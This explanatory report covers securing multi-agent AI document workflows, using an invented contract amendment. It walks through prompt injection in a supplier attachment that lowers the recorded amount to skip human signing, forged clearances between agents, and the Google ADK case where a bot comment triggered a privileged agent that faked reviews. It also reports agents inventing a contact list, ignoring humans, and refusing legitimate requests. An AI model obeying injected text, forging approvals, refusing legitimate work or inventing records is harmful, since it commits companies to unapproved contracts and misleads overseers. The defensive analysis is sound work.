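# Security of document workflows run by several AI agents: handoffs, shared tools and approvals

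## How a document passes through a chain of agents, and where it can be manipulated

In a multi-agent document workflow, several AI agents take a document from first draft to archive. One agent writes the document, others review it, another approves it and the last one files it. The documents are often important ones, such as contracts, payment instructions and personnel files. The workflow is secure if the company is bound only by documents it meant to approve and nobody reads or changes a document without authorization.

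An agent is a language model that has a role and a set of tools and acts in several steps. Xu (2026) describes these steps as a loop in *AI Agent Systems*. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory and proposes an action, which a check accepts or rejects. If the action is accepted, it runs and changes both the outside world and the memory that the next round starts from. For example, an agent drafts a clause, saves it in the company's files and sends it to the legal department, whereas a chatbot that has no such loop drafts the clause and leaves the rest to a person.

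The agents in a chain share two services. The repository stores the documents, their versions and their access rights. The workflow tool records each document's state (draft, in review, approved, archived) and moves it to the next one. In a handoff, one agent passes a document, a task or a decision to the next agent. Some handoffs are free text, like an email, and others are forms with fixed fields. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count two agents as linked even if they only read and write the same files.

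The survey *Work Agents* (2026) calls a process a workflow if another stage or person relies on what each stage produces. Much of the software that splits a job among several agents doesn't fit this definition. For example, a research assistant could divide a question among its sub-agents differently, and nobody would mind as long as the answer was as good. A contract process with a legal review required by the company does fit, because a contract that skipped the review would be defective even if it were well written.

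Companies split document work among several agents mainly to limit what each one can access. *Queen-Bee Agents* (2026), a design for enterprise agent systems, starts from the observation that a single agent with broad abilities often has equally broad privileges. An agent that handled every step of a contract would need access to the inbox, the contract files, the budget and the signature, and anyone who misled it once could use all four. Xu notes that specialised agents can also check one another, although coordinating them adds work. Splitting the work also lets a company maintain separation of duties, the old rule that no single party may both prepare and approve the same sensitive item.

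### An invented example: a €40,000 contract amendment

Suppose a supplier emails a company to propose a €40,000 amendment to their contract. Every step from here on uses this invented example.

An author agent reads the email, finds the existing contract in the repository, drafts the amendment and sets its state to "in review". A legal agent checks the terms, a finance agent checks the price against the budget, and a security agent checks which data and systems the supplier would get access to. An approver agent may sign amendments of up to €25,000. This amendment exceeds that limit, so a human has to sign it. An archive agent then files the signed version with the record of who approved it.

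Most of the trouble in this case arises because the text originally came from an outsider and the amount is above the approver agent's limit.

### What such systems look like in 2026, and how well they work

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EntCollabBench, the public test that most closely resembles this company. It simulates an organisation with 11 agents in six departments and eight service systems: IT tickets, HR, customer service, code, email, calendar, chat and a shared drive. Permissions come in two layers. An agent sees only the tools for its role, and it holds a separate identity token for each system, so a server will reject any call without a valid token. The three approval agents (finance, legal and procurement) can only read documents in a local workspace and return a decision. The reviewers in the €40,000 example could work the same way,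 so that they could object to the amendment but not rewrite it.

In 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, the agents change company records. In the other 100, the approval agents judge requests against rules from GitLab's public handbook and the EU's data protection regulation. Yu and colleagues ran twelve models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished the most tasks (62.00%), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (52.67%) and GPT-5.4 (42.33%).

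Individual agents did much better than the chains they belonged to. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, an agent did its own part correctly about 88% of the time on single-stage tasks. If three agents in a row each succeed 88% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three succeed only about 68% of the time. Much of the loss came at the handoffs, where agents left out a required delegation or sent the next agent a job without the text or file it needed. The agent that maintains knowledge articles passed 64.4% of its evaluations when it started the task itself, and 34.4% when the HR agent started it.

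Approvals that ran over several stages had the worst results. The top score was 40% (8 of 20 tasks), and it came from the small GPT-5-mini, so the ranking there means little. Among three-stage approval tasks, 61.4% were still correct after the first stage, 30.1% after the second and 22.3% at the end.

The benchmark simulates a company with tidy records, and a panel of three models did much of the grading, though it agreed with human graders in 97 of the 100 cases that Yu and colleagues checked. The tested models date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so scores would probably be higher today. But the benchmark includes no attacker, so it only measures how often the chains failed when everyone involved wanted them to work.

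Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 deliberately connected agents were rare outside coding tools. Where firms do arrange agents in stages, often only one is active at a time, and it passes the full context to the next. But agents that work for different employees may already encounter each other in shared documents and calendars, so a company can have some of the problems of a chain without having designed one.

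### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that an agent treats as an instruction. An attacker may type it directly into the system, but the indirect form matters more in a document chain. In that form, the attacker writes text that an agent later reads during its normal work.

The weakness exists because language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can keep database commands and data apart, so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whether a sentence came from the employer or from a stranger. Training models and clearly marking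 outside text make the attack harder, but David C doubts that anything will ever rule it out, and warns in particular against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase.

In the example, the supplier's attachment might contain a passage meant for the software, not the buyer. The author agent follows it and enters an amount below €25,000 in the workflow tool, while the contract text still says €40,000. The approver agent relies on the amount in the workflow tool, finds it within its limit and signs. No human sees the amendment. The failure is that text from the supplier could determine who has to sign. A few lines of ordinary program code that compared the two amounts before any signature would have caught the mismatch.

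David C passes on the design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An author agent that has just read the supplier's email could then write a draft but not set the field that determines the signatory. The rule is harder to apply further down the chain, because the legal agent receives a company draft and may have no sign that half of it came from outside. Labels on the data are meant to carry that information along by recording how secret the data is and how far to trust its origin.

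### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that misuses its legitimate authority because a less privileged party caused it to. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing information with debugging output.

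The compiler's code had been correct until somebody gave the program its extra permission, and Hardy could not find a faulty line in it. The problem arose because the compiler held authority "stemming from two sources", its owner and its user, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given write.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An action on a resource makes the agent a confused deputy when

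(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Suppose a purchasing clerk may open only one department's contracts, while the legal agent may open all of them. The clerk asks the legal agent whether a supplier's new price is in line with what other departments pay. When the agent looks this up and answers, the clerk learns the terms of contracts that were off limits, perhaps without meaning any harm. A filter for injected text would not catch this because there was none.

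Current models are not reliable at noticing this. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave 11 model configurations 100 tasks, each in two versions. The request was the same in both, but the company's records made it permissible in one and not in the other. An agent passed only if it did the work in the first case and did no harm in the second. GPT 6.2 Astra managed this 59.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%, a statistical tie, and they failed in opposite ways. Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it might. GPT 6.2 Astra did that far less often and instead refused or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. (A legitimate action that a check refuses is a false denial.)

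Zhao and Lin chose those tasks partly because models failed them, so the scores overstate how often models fail. On a separate set of 24 tasks, fixed before any model saw them, GPT 6.2 Astra passed 93.1%. In half of these tasks, the agent could break a rule merely by reading. On that half, a short checklist of what to verify brought the pass rates of all four tested models to between 97% and 100%. It seems the models could apply the rules well enough but often did not look for them first. Nothing outside the agent blocked forbidden calls in these tests, and Zhao and Lin treat the agent's judgment as one layer of defence, not a substitute for technical enforcement.

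Prompt injection can be seen as a special case of the confused deputy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that injected text gains the authority of the human the agent works for. The author agent is the deputy if the supplier's attachment gets it to change a field that the supplier isn't allowed to change.

### Three causes of a wrong result

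An outsider's text is only one of the ways in which the €40,000 amendment can go wrong.

The second is an insider with few privileges, either an employee or a compromised agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a low-privilege agent forges a message that a higher-privilege agent accepts as legitimate and acts on. For example, a compromised security agent can't sign anything, but it can falsely tell the approver agent that legal and finance have cleared the amendment. Reid and colleagues observe that receiving agents tend to assume that upstream requests are authorized.

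The third cause is honest error, with no attacker. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans kept telling them there was no list. A company is more likely to meet the more ordinary error seen in EntCollabBench, where agents that could not find the record they were supposed to update created a new one. In the example, that would leave the amendment attached to a duplicate contract.

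Injected text, a forged clearance from a colleague and an honest mistake may all leave the same result in the repository, a contract with the wrong terms and an approval next to it. They need different defences, because a filter for injected text does not stop a forged clearance, and verifying who sent a message does not catch the true sender's mistake. Comparing the result with the original contract and the company's limits can help in all three cases, since it does not depend on how the error got in.

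### Where manipulation can enter

Researchers have so far tested some entry points more than others. *DelegateGuard* (2026) covers three of them: tool output, shared memory and messages between agents. Its benchmark combines each of these with five office workflows, one of which summarises confidential contracts, and three kinds of violation (sending data outside, enlarging an agent's authority, and reusing a permission after its withdrawal), for 45 attacks in total. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) is much broader and lists 193 threats. In one, an attacker files a request on a Friday because the workflow tool approves anything nobody has answered within two hours. A language model generated the candidate threats and an expert reviewed them, so the list describes what could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

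For the €40,000 amendment, six points matter:

- In the source material, the supplier's email or attachment carries text that the author agent treats as an instruction, and the draft contains terms that nobody at the company asked for.
- In the message between agents, the note to the finance agent gives a lower amount than the draft does, or omits that a human must sign.
- In shared memory, an old entry lists the supplier as pre-approved, and every agent that reads it takes it for company policy.
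- In the review, the legal agent passes the amendment because the draft itself asserts that outside lawyers have cleared it.
- In the gap between approval and action, someone changes the document after the human has approved it, and the company sends the supplier a version that the human never saw.
- In the archive, the agent files the wrong version or loses the record of who approved it, and next year's author agent starts its draft from that file.

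## Deciding what each agent may do in the shared tools

A company can prevent part of this before any agent runs, by deciding which actions the repository and the workflow tool will accept from which agent. The usual way to write that down is a table with a row for each role and a column for each action. For the €40,000 amendment, it might look like this:

| Role | Read | Edit | Comment | Approve | Change state | Export | Delete |
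|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author agent | Supplier's email, this contract | Contract text, while in draft | Yes | Never | Draft → in review | No | No |
| Legal agent | This contract, standard terms | No | Yes, with verdict | Never | In review → draft | No | No |
| Finance agent | This contract, its budget line | No | Yes, with verdict | Never | In review → draft | No | No |
| Security agent | This contract, the systems it covers | No | Yes, with verdict | Never | In review → draft | No | No |
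| Approver agent | This contract, the verdicts | No | Yes | Amendments, up to €25,000 per contract and year | In review → draft | No | No |
| Human signer | Everything about this contract | No | Yes | Any amount | In review → draft | Signed version | No |
| Archive agent | Signed version, approval record | No | No | Never | Approved → archived | No | No |

The workflow tool uses ordinary program code to set a document to "approved" once it has a pass from all three reviewers and an approval from someone whose limit covers the amount. Nobody in the table can set that status. The tool accepts each reviewer's verdict only from that reviewer's own account, so a compromised security agent can't report that legal and finance have cleared the amendment.

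Only the author agent can edit, and only while the document is a draft. A legal agent that finds a bad clause has to comment and send the document back, which adds another round. If it could fix the clause itself, the approver would see wording that no other agent had checked. The author agent can edit the contract text but not the amount that determines who signs, which is stored in the workflow tool. Code copies that amount from the contract's price table.

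The table sets the approval limit as a total per contract and year. With a limit per document, somebody could split the €40,000 amendment into two of €20,000, and the approver agent would sign both. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a similar problem with limits on single agents, which don't add up to a limit on the whole task. Two agents that may each make one purchase will make two between them.

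An agent's limits also need to cover the kind of commitment it may make. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the sum may be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody authorized the agent to make contracts. In this workflow, the approver agent may sign only amendments.

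Each agent can read only this contract and whatever it needs to judge it. Companies easily grant too much read access because reading changes nothing, but as OpenAI notes, a company can't always undo a disclosure. Requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo what the agent has already read. Limiting read access will cause some false denials. For instance, the legal agent can't look up how the company worded the same clause for another supplier, so someone has to keep the standard terms up to date. But the limit also prevents the purchasing clerk from the earlier example from using the legal agent to learn what other departments pay.

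No agent may export documents. It is reasonable to let an agent read confidential files or send documents out, but an agent that can do both could leak those files. The workflow tool therefore sends the signed version to the address in the supplier's record, and the human signer can send it by hand if that fails. No agent may delete documents either, since an agent that can delete a version can delete the evidence of what it changed. Records staff remove old documents under the company's retention rules.

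OpenAI proposes checking such a row by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious result an agent can cause before somebody else has to decide. For the author agent, this is a bad draft and three wasted reviews. For the approver agent, it is a signed bad contract worth up to €25,000. A company that can't accept that loss should lower the limit rather than rely on a better prompt. Short rows also help agents do their ordinary work. Nguyen and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents with 20 or more tools chose the wrong one up to half the time, although the rate varies with the model and the tools.

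All of this depends on what the tools enforce. Wei and Xiong describe how a restriction can be lost when a policy is implemented in software. For example, a company allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, an administrator turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. The agent can now write to anyone. In the same way, "Edit, while in draft" can end up as write access to a folder. Some tools don't check who is calling. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Of these, 40.55% exposed tools without authentication.

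### Separation of duties, by role and by document

The "never" entries in the approve column are there for separation of duties. Bookkeepers practised it long before computers, and David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems mainly protected secrets, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. Someone who did all four could pay for goods that never came. With four people, the books should match reality unless some of them conspire.

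Clark and Wilson added a rule that whoever writes or certifies a program that changes the data may not also run it. This rule may matter more for agents than it did for accounting software. An approver agent's instructions are in effect such a program. An employee who can edit those instructions and also submits contracts can get their own contracts approved without any right to approve contracts.

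Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, covers separation of duties. It requires an organisation to document which duties it separates among individuals and to set access rights to match. NIST warns that violations can span several systems. For example, the workflow tool may refuse every approval from the author agent while the repository lets the same agent write to the folder that holds the approval records.

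"The author role never approves" is a static rule, so an administrator can check it against the table before any document exists. But it doesn't stop a party that holds two roles from approving its own edits. Suppose the head of purchasing signs large contracts and also drafts some of them. She opens the supplier's amendment as an author, changes the payment term from 60 days to immediate payment, and signs it the next day as the human signer. Each action is allowed by the role she is using. Preventing this requires a per-document rule that whoever edited a document may not approve it. To apply that rule, the workflow tool has to check the document's version history.

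Elisa Bertino, Elena Ferrari and Vijayalakshmi Atluri worked out how to write and enforce such rules in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999). In their example, a clerk prepares a tax refund cheque, two different managers approve or reject it, a third manager makes the final decision, and a clerk who didn't prepare the cheque issues it. The managers all hold the same role, so a table of roles can't ensure that they are different people.

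Rules of this kind can leave nobody eligible to sign. If a company has two signers and both have corrected the draft, neither may sign it. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri designed a system that works out in advance which assignments leave enough people for the later steps. A workflow tool could do a simple version of this by refusing one signer's edits once the other has changed the draft.

With agents, the names in the version history can mislead. If the head of purchasing tells the author agent to change the payment term, the history shows the agent as editor and her as approver. The rule therefore has to include the person behind the agent. Let E(d) be the set of everyone who edited document d, together with every employee on whose instructions an agent edited it. A party p acting for an employee q may then approve d only if

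p's role allows approval, and {p, q} ∩ E(d) = ∅.

Here q has to be a particular employee. If q were "the company", every agent would share it and the rule would block every approval. When the workflow tool starts the approver agent automatically, there is no q and the rule checks only the agent.

### How agents undermine the separation

The rule compares identities, so it doesn't work if the agents share one. Saboo and Dong (2026) write in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that in most multi-agent systems every process uses the same pool of database connections. If the six agents in the example all logged in with one service account, the record would show that account as both editor and approver of every small amendment. The workflow tool would refuse every approval from the approver agent, and someone facing a deadline would probably switch the rule off.

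Saboo and Dong, both at Google, recommend giving each agent its own service account and signing key. The database then verifies the agent's signature before it accepts a change. The signature shows which agent made the change, but not whether someone had misled that agent. For example, if instructions in an attachment trick an author agent into entering the wrong amount, the agent will still sign the change with a valid key.

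A separate account can also come with too many rights. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compromised a single agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and gained privileged access because the default permissions were too broad.

Another security gap arises when an agent can start a second agent with wider rights. Wei and Xiong's principle is that delegation may only narrow authority, so a helper can do no more than its caller. They prove this for a formal model and haven't measured it in a running system. In a document chain, the principle suits helpers but not handoffs. If the approver agent were limited to the author agent's rights, it could never approve anything. It needs to act on its own rights, so the author agent must not be able to start or instruct it. The workflow tool should start it when the verdicts are in, always with the same instructions.

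Agents can also approve for one another. Two departments might let their approver agents sign each other's contracts, so that every contract carries two names. Clark and Wilson accepted that conspiracy defeats separation of duties, and suggested choosing the people for a step at random so that conspirators can't count on being assigned together. Random selection helps less with agents, because two agents that run on the same model may be misled by the same attachment without conspiring, so their approvals are less independent than those of two people.

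Write access to shared memory can amount to a right to approve. If the approver agent checks that memory to see whether a supplier is pre-approved, every agent that can write to it can pre-approve suppliers. The public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-18236* (OSV, 2026) describes a related flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. An attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge the confirmation that a tool required before it ran. ADK did not compare the confirmation with the original request. A list of pre-approved suppliers should be kept in the repository as a document with its own author and approver, and agents should not be allowed to change it through memory.

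### The Google ADK case

ADK's own code repository shows several of these failures together. Google keeps it on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change or report a problem. In mid-2026, agents handled some of this incoming work. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an outsider could have used one of these agents to start another. Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case of its kind in a production system.

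One agent sorted proposals from the public and could read, label and comment on them. A second agent had wider rights and started only when someone with a trusted role in the project posted a comment beginning with a certain command. But the sorting agent commented through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status. If an outsider's proposal got the sorting agent to post the command, the comment would come from a collaborator's account, so it would start the second agent with the outsider's text as its instructions.

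Flutter, another Google project, gates the same command in one of its workflows. For comments, the workflow checks that the sender is a user account, that the text begins with the command, and that the account belongs to an owner, member or collaborator. It does not check where the text came from. The user-account check would stop an account registered as a bot, but adk-bot was registered as a user.

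Lisichkin tested the attack in a copy of the setup, with a personal account in place of adk-bot, and did not break into Google's systems. The sorting agent posted the command and the privileged agent ran. The privileged agent's access token could not change code, but it could edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and submit approving reviews. Lisichkin used these rights to fake a complete record in which a maintainer asked for an automated review and the reviewing agent found nothing wrong. In the contract example, the human signer would open the amendment and see clearances that no reviewer had given.

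Within days of the discovery, the repository gained two more workflows with the same weakness. One used an agent to analyse every new problem report, and the other used an agent to write code to fix a problem once a collaborator asked for it in a comment. The analysing agent again posted as adk-bot, so it could make that request itself. This time the privileged workflow had access to adk-bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key, and Lisichkin demonstrated that the token could be stolen. Public information didn't show whether the token would have allowed changes to the main code.

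Lisichkin quotes Google as replying that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, so Google credited the first report but paid nothing for it. Google still hardened the repository, though Lisichkin doesn't describe the changes in detail. By 2 July, Google had removed the two newer workflows, but adk-bot's token still had broad rights. On 21 July, Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Google also pointed to an internal import and review step that code had to pass before it reached the codebase. Lisichkin agrees that such safeguards, which put human review outside the agents' reach, kept the flaws from compromising the project.

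Saboo and Dong's advice appeared four weeks after the fix and doesn't mention the case. Giving each agent its own account would have helped, as long as the public-facing agents' accounts were not collaborators, because the existing gates would then have blocked them. The signatures that Saboo and Dong recommend would not have been enough, because the comment did come from adk-bot.

The case also shows that the right in the "comment" column is riskier than it looks. Commenting was among the sorting agent's most modest rights, but it let that agent start the privileged agent because another program treated comments as commands. In the contract chain, the workflow tool should accept a change of state only through its own function, from an account whose row allows it, and should ignore commands in comments.

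### What separate identities and short-lived rights cost

OpenAI says each agent should have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and companies should avoid shared and long-lived credentials. When an employee gives an agent a task, the system creates a token that is tied to both of them and records the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action.

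That takes a lot of administration. EntCollabBench, the simulated company described earlier, has 11 agents and eight systems, so a separate credential for each agent on each system could mean up to 88 credentials. Someone has to own each identity, review its rights when the agent's job changes and retire it when the agent is removed. Short-lived credentials also have to be renewed. If the human signer takes three days over the amendment, a credential issued on the first day will probably have expired, and the archive agent will be wrongly denied access unless the workflow tool issues a new one.

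OpenAI acknowledges that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users toward less governed tools. If an employee gives up on the official chain and pastes the contract into a private chatbot, none of the rules in the table apply. OpenAI suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening an agent's rights as evidence grows that the limits work. It gives no figures for how much the controls hinder work, and because it sells agents, it has an interest in making safe deployment look manageable.

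The ADK case suggests which protections to put in place first. Separate accounts without collaborator rank would have stopped the public-facing agents from starting the privileged ones in both sets of workflows. Short-lived credentials would have helped less. In the first set, GitHub had issued the privileged agent's token for that one job, and it could still be used to fake a review. In the later set, a short lifetime would have limited how long a thief could use adk-bot's token. Stopping the agent would not have solved that problem because, as OpenAI warns, tokens that other services already hold may stay valid after a task ends.

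For a chain of six agents, separate accounts add little overhead and should come first. Short-lived credentials are worth the extra work for the approver agent, which can commit the company to a contract, and for the author agent, which reads what outsiders send. The archive agent can probably use a longer-lived credential, as long as it can only read and file signed documents in the repository.

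## Labelling documents so that restrictions travel with them

The permission table controls which documents an agent may open, but not where their contents go next. Suppose the company also lets the author agent read its internal price list, which shows what other suppliers charge. While drafting the €40,000 amendment, the agent copies two of those prices into the text to justify a discount. The draft is an ordinary contract document, so the legal and security agents can now read the prices. The supplier will also see them when the workflow tool sends out the signed version, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions in the table.

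*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes access control as a gate that either allows or denies access. Information-flow control tracks data after access is granted. It attaches a label to each document, computes a label for everything an agent derives from that document, and checks the derived label before the text goes anywhere else.

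Labels only work if nobody along the way can remove them. In ordinary file sharing, the owner of a document decides who else may see it, so an attacker who misleads the owner's agent can decide this too. Under mandatory access control, the company sets the rules centrally, and neither users nor agents can change or waive them. Similarly, in Wei and Xiong's model, a text's source determines how far it counts as an instruction, whatever the text contains, so a supplier can't give an attachment more authority by describing it as company policy.

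### Bell–LaPadula, Biba and the Chinese Wall

Mandatory rules come from the military systems that Clark and Wilson contrasted with business ones. David Bell and Leonard La Padula of the MITRE Corporation wrote down the rules for secrecy in 1973. Let c(x) be the secrecy level of an agent or a document. Agent a may

read document d only if c(d) ≤ c(a), and write to d only if c(a) ≤ c(d).

An author agent cleared for confidential material can read the price list, but not a board paper marked secret. The writing rule, which has no equivalent in the permission table, stops this agent from writing to any document that the supplier may read. The rule treats anything the agent writes as text that could contain anything it was able to read, so nobody has to inspect the text to apply it.

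Kenneth Biba turned these rules around in 1977 to protect the trustworthiness of data. If t(x) is the trust level, agent a may

read d only if t(a) ≤ t(d), and write to d only if t(d) ≤ t(a).

A highly trusted approver agent may therefore not read the supplier's attachment, and an author agent that handles mail from outsiders may not edit the company's standard terms. Biba also described a milder version, in which an agent may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. David C's rule that outside text should lower a model's privileges is a version of this. Agent systems often treat secrecy the same way, with an agent's level depending on what it has read so far.

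David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall in 1989 for firms whose clients compete with each other. It has no levels. Let f(d) be the firm that document d is about, and k(d) the group of competitors to which that firm belongs. Agent a may read d only if, for every document e that it has already read,

f(e) = f(d) or k(e) ≠ k(d).

Suppose two rival suppliers bid for the same work. The author agent may open either bid, but once it has opened one, it may not open the other, so it can't mention one bidder's price in a letter to the other. A second rule restricts where the agent may write, to keep the price from spreading through a third firm's file.

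The wall has to be permanent for a person, because people can't forget a price on request. An agent that starts each run with an empty context doesn't remember earlier runs, so a company could apply the wall to each run separately. Shared memory would undermine this, because a note saved during one run could reveal the price in a later one.

### The labels on the €40,000 amendment

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine labels by raising secrecy and lowering trust. If a text draws on two sources with secrecy levels c₁ and c₂ and trust levels t₁ and t₂, and the levels form a simple scale, its label is

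(max(c₁, c₂), min(t₁, t₂)).

The supplier's email is untrusted, and it is public in the sense that it contains no company secrets. The price list is confidential and trusted. The draft is therefore confidential and untrusted, even if it contains only one sentence from each.

Text may then move from source s to destination d only if c(s) ≤ c(d) and t(d) ≤ t(s). Applied to the draft, this gives the following results:

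| Next step | What the destination requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The three reviewing agents read the draft | Clearance for confidential text | Allowed, but their verdicts become untrusted |
| Code copies the amount that decides who signs | Trusted input | Refused |
| The workflow tool sets the state to "approved" | Trusted verdicts | Refused |
| The workflow tool sends the contract to the supplier | Public text | Refused |
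| The archive agent files the contract | A confidential store | Allowed, and the label stays on the file |

The labels have stopped the two prices from leaking, but they have also blocked an honest amendment. No number of favourable reviews would unblock the amendment, because an agent that reads untrusted text may have reached its conclusion by following instructions in that text. Girrens and Wang apply the same reasoning to summaries. If a summary of an untrusted email counted as trusted, an attacker could get any text trusted by having a model rewrite it.

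Labels can also list a document's permitted readers, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes. Only readers on both lists may read a text that draws on two documents. Suppose purchasing, legal, finance and the supplier may read the contract, but only purchasing and finance may read the price list. A draft based on both is then open only to purchasing and finance. This rightly excludes the supplier, but it also excludes the legal agent, which has to review the draft.

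The label must also stay with the document each time it moves between systems. If the repository stores "confidential, untrusted" and the workflow tool has no field for that label, the restriction is lost without an error message. Wei and Xiong prove, in their formal model, that a chain of checkpoints keeps every restriction if labels arrive intact and mean the same on both sides. A workflow tool should therefore reject a document without a label instead of treating it as public.

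### Releasing secrets and endorsing untrusted text

The amendment can go ahead only with exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds: declassification, which releases specified secret content, and endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

The company has to declassify the amendment before the supplier can receive it. The head of purchasing could read the final text and release it, or a program could first search it for figures from the price list. Either way, the exception should apply only to this text, and the price list should stay confidential. The supplier's text must also not influence the decision to release. Costa and colleagues relate this to the older idea of robust declassification, which lets secret data leave only if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. Without that condition, the supplier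 could put a request for the price list in the attachment, and that request could trigger the exception.

Endorsement is needed in two places. One is the amount that decides who signs. A strict rule forbids copying it from the contract's price table, because the table is part of an untrusted draft. The company can reasonably endorse the number, since it is the sum that the table obliges the company to pay, whoever wrote it. (A clause elsewhere in the contract that adds fees would still get through.)

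The other is the reviewers' verdicts. For amendments of up to €25,000, the company could decide that three passes make a draft trusted enough for the approver agent to sign. It would then be relying on agents that the supplier's text may have misled, since the decision doesn't make their verdicts more reliable. Because of the label, the company has to make that decision openly. Above €25,000, the human's signature is the endorsement.

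A digital signature on the supplier's email is not enough for either purpose, since the signature only proves who sent the email. Every exception also creates another place where mistakes can happen. *APPA* (2026), a design for recovering from labels that have become too strict, uses registered conversions to assign labels to data from unresolved sources. A conversion that returns too permissive a label can let data pass a check it should have failed.

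### How agent systems enforce labels

In agent systems, ordinary code outside the model tracks the labels and checks them before each action. Much of the recent work builds on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can use tools, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, as systems that use this pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

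In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model turns the user's request into program code before any document is opened. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that standard program analysis can then check the plan. But a correct plan can still carry a wrong value. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a homeowner's request to give a daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message, and the system gave access to the attacker's ID. In the contract chain, the wrong value could be a bank account. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL can require a value to come from a trusted source, but somebody has to write that policy for each tool.

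FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, puts a tool result into a named variable whenever reading it would make the planner's label more restrictive. The planner can forward the variable without seeing its contents. If the planner needs a fact from the contents, a separate model extracts it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text because the attacker then controls only one bit. This is a weak safeguard for a review, because that bit is the verdict the attacker wants to change.

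Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted injections. FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies, but every planner they tested, including FIDES, let attacks through with the policy checks off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. FIDES's guarantee covers only direct copying. If an agent sends the supplier a reminder only when there is money left in the budget, the supplier can infer that money is left, even if the reminder doesn't mention the budget.

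#### SEAgent

SEAgent (January 2026), by Ji and colleagues, is a mandatory access control framework against privilege escalation, which they define as any action beyond what the user's request requires. It labels tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, how far to trust its results and whether those results are personal. While the agents work, program code builds a graph of which component has passed information to which, and searches it for forbidden paths before each tool call. One policy forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie in between. This covers the confused deputy problem, because a path that runs through a trusted agent is still forbidden.

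With four such policies, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.14% for an unprotected agent to 0%. It was also 0% on an extended version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where poisoned database entries had succeeded against the unprotected agent in up to 80% of attempts. The only evidence on confused deputies is one worked case, in which an untrusted browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

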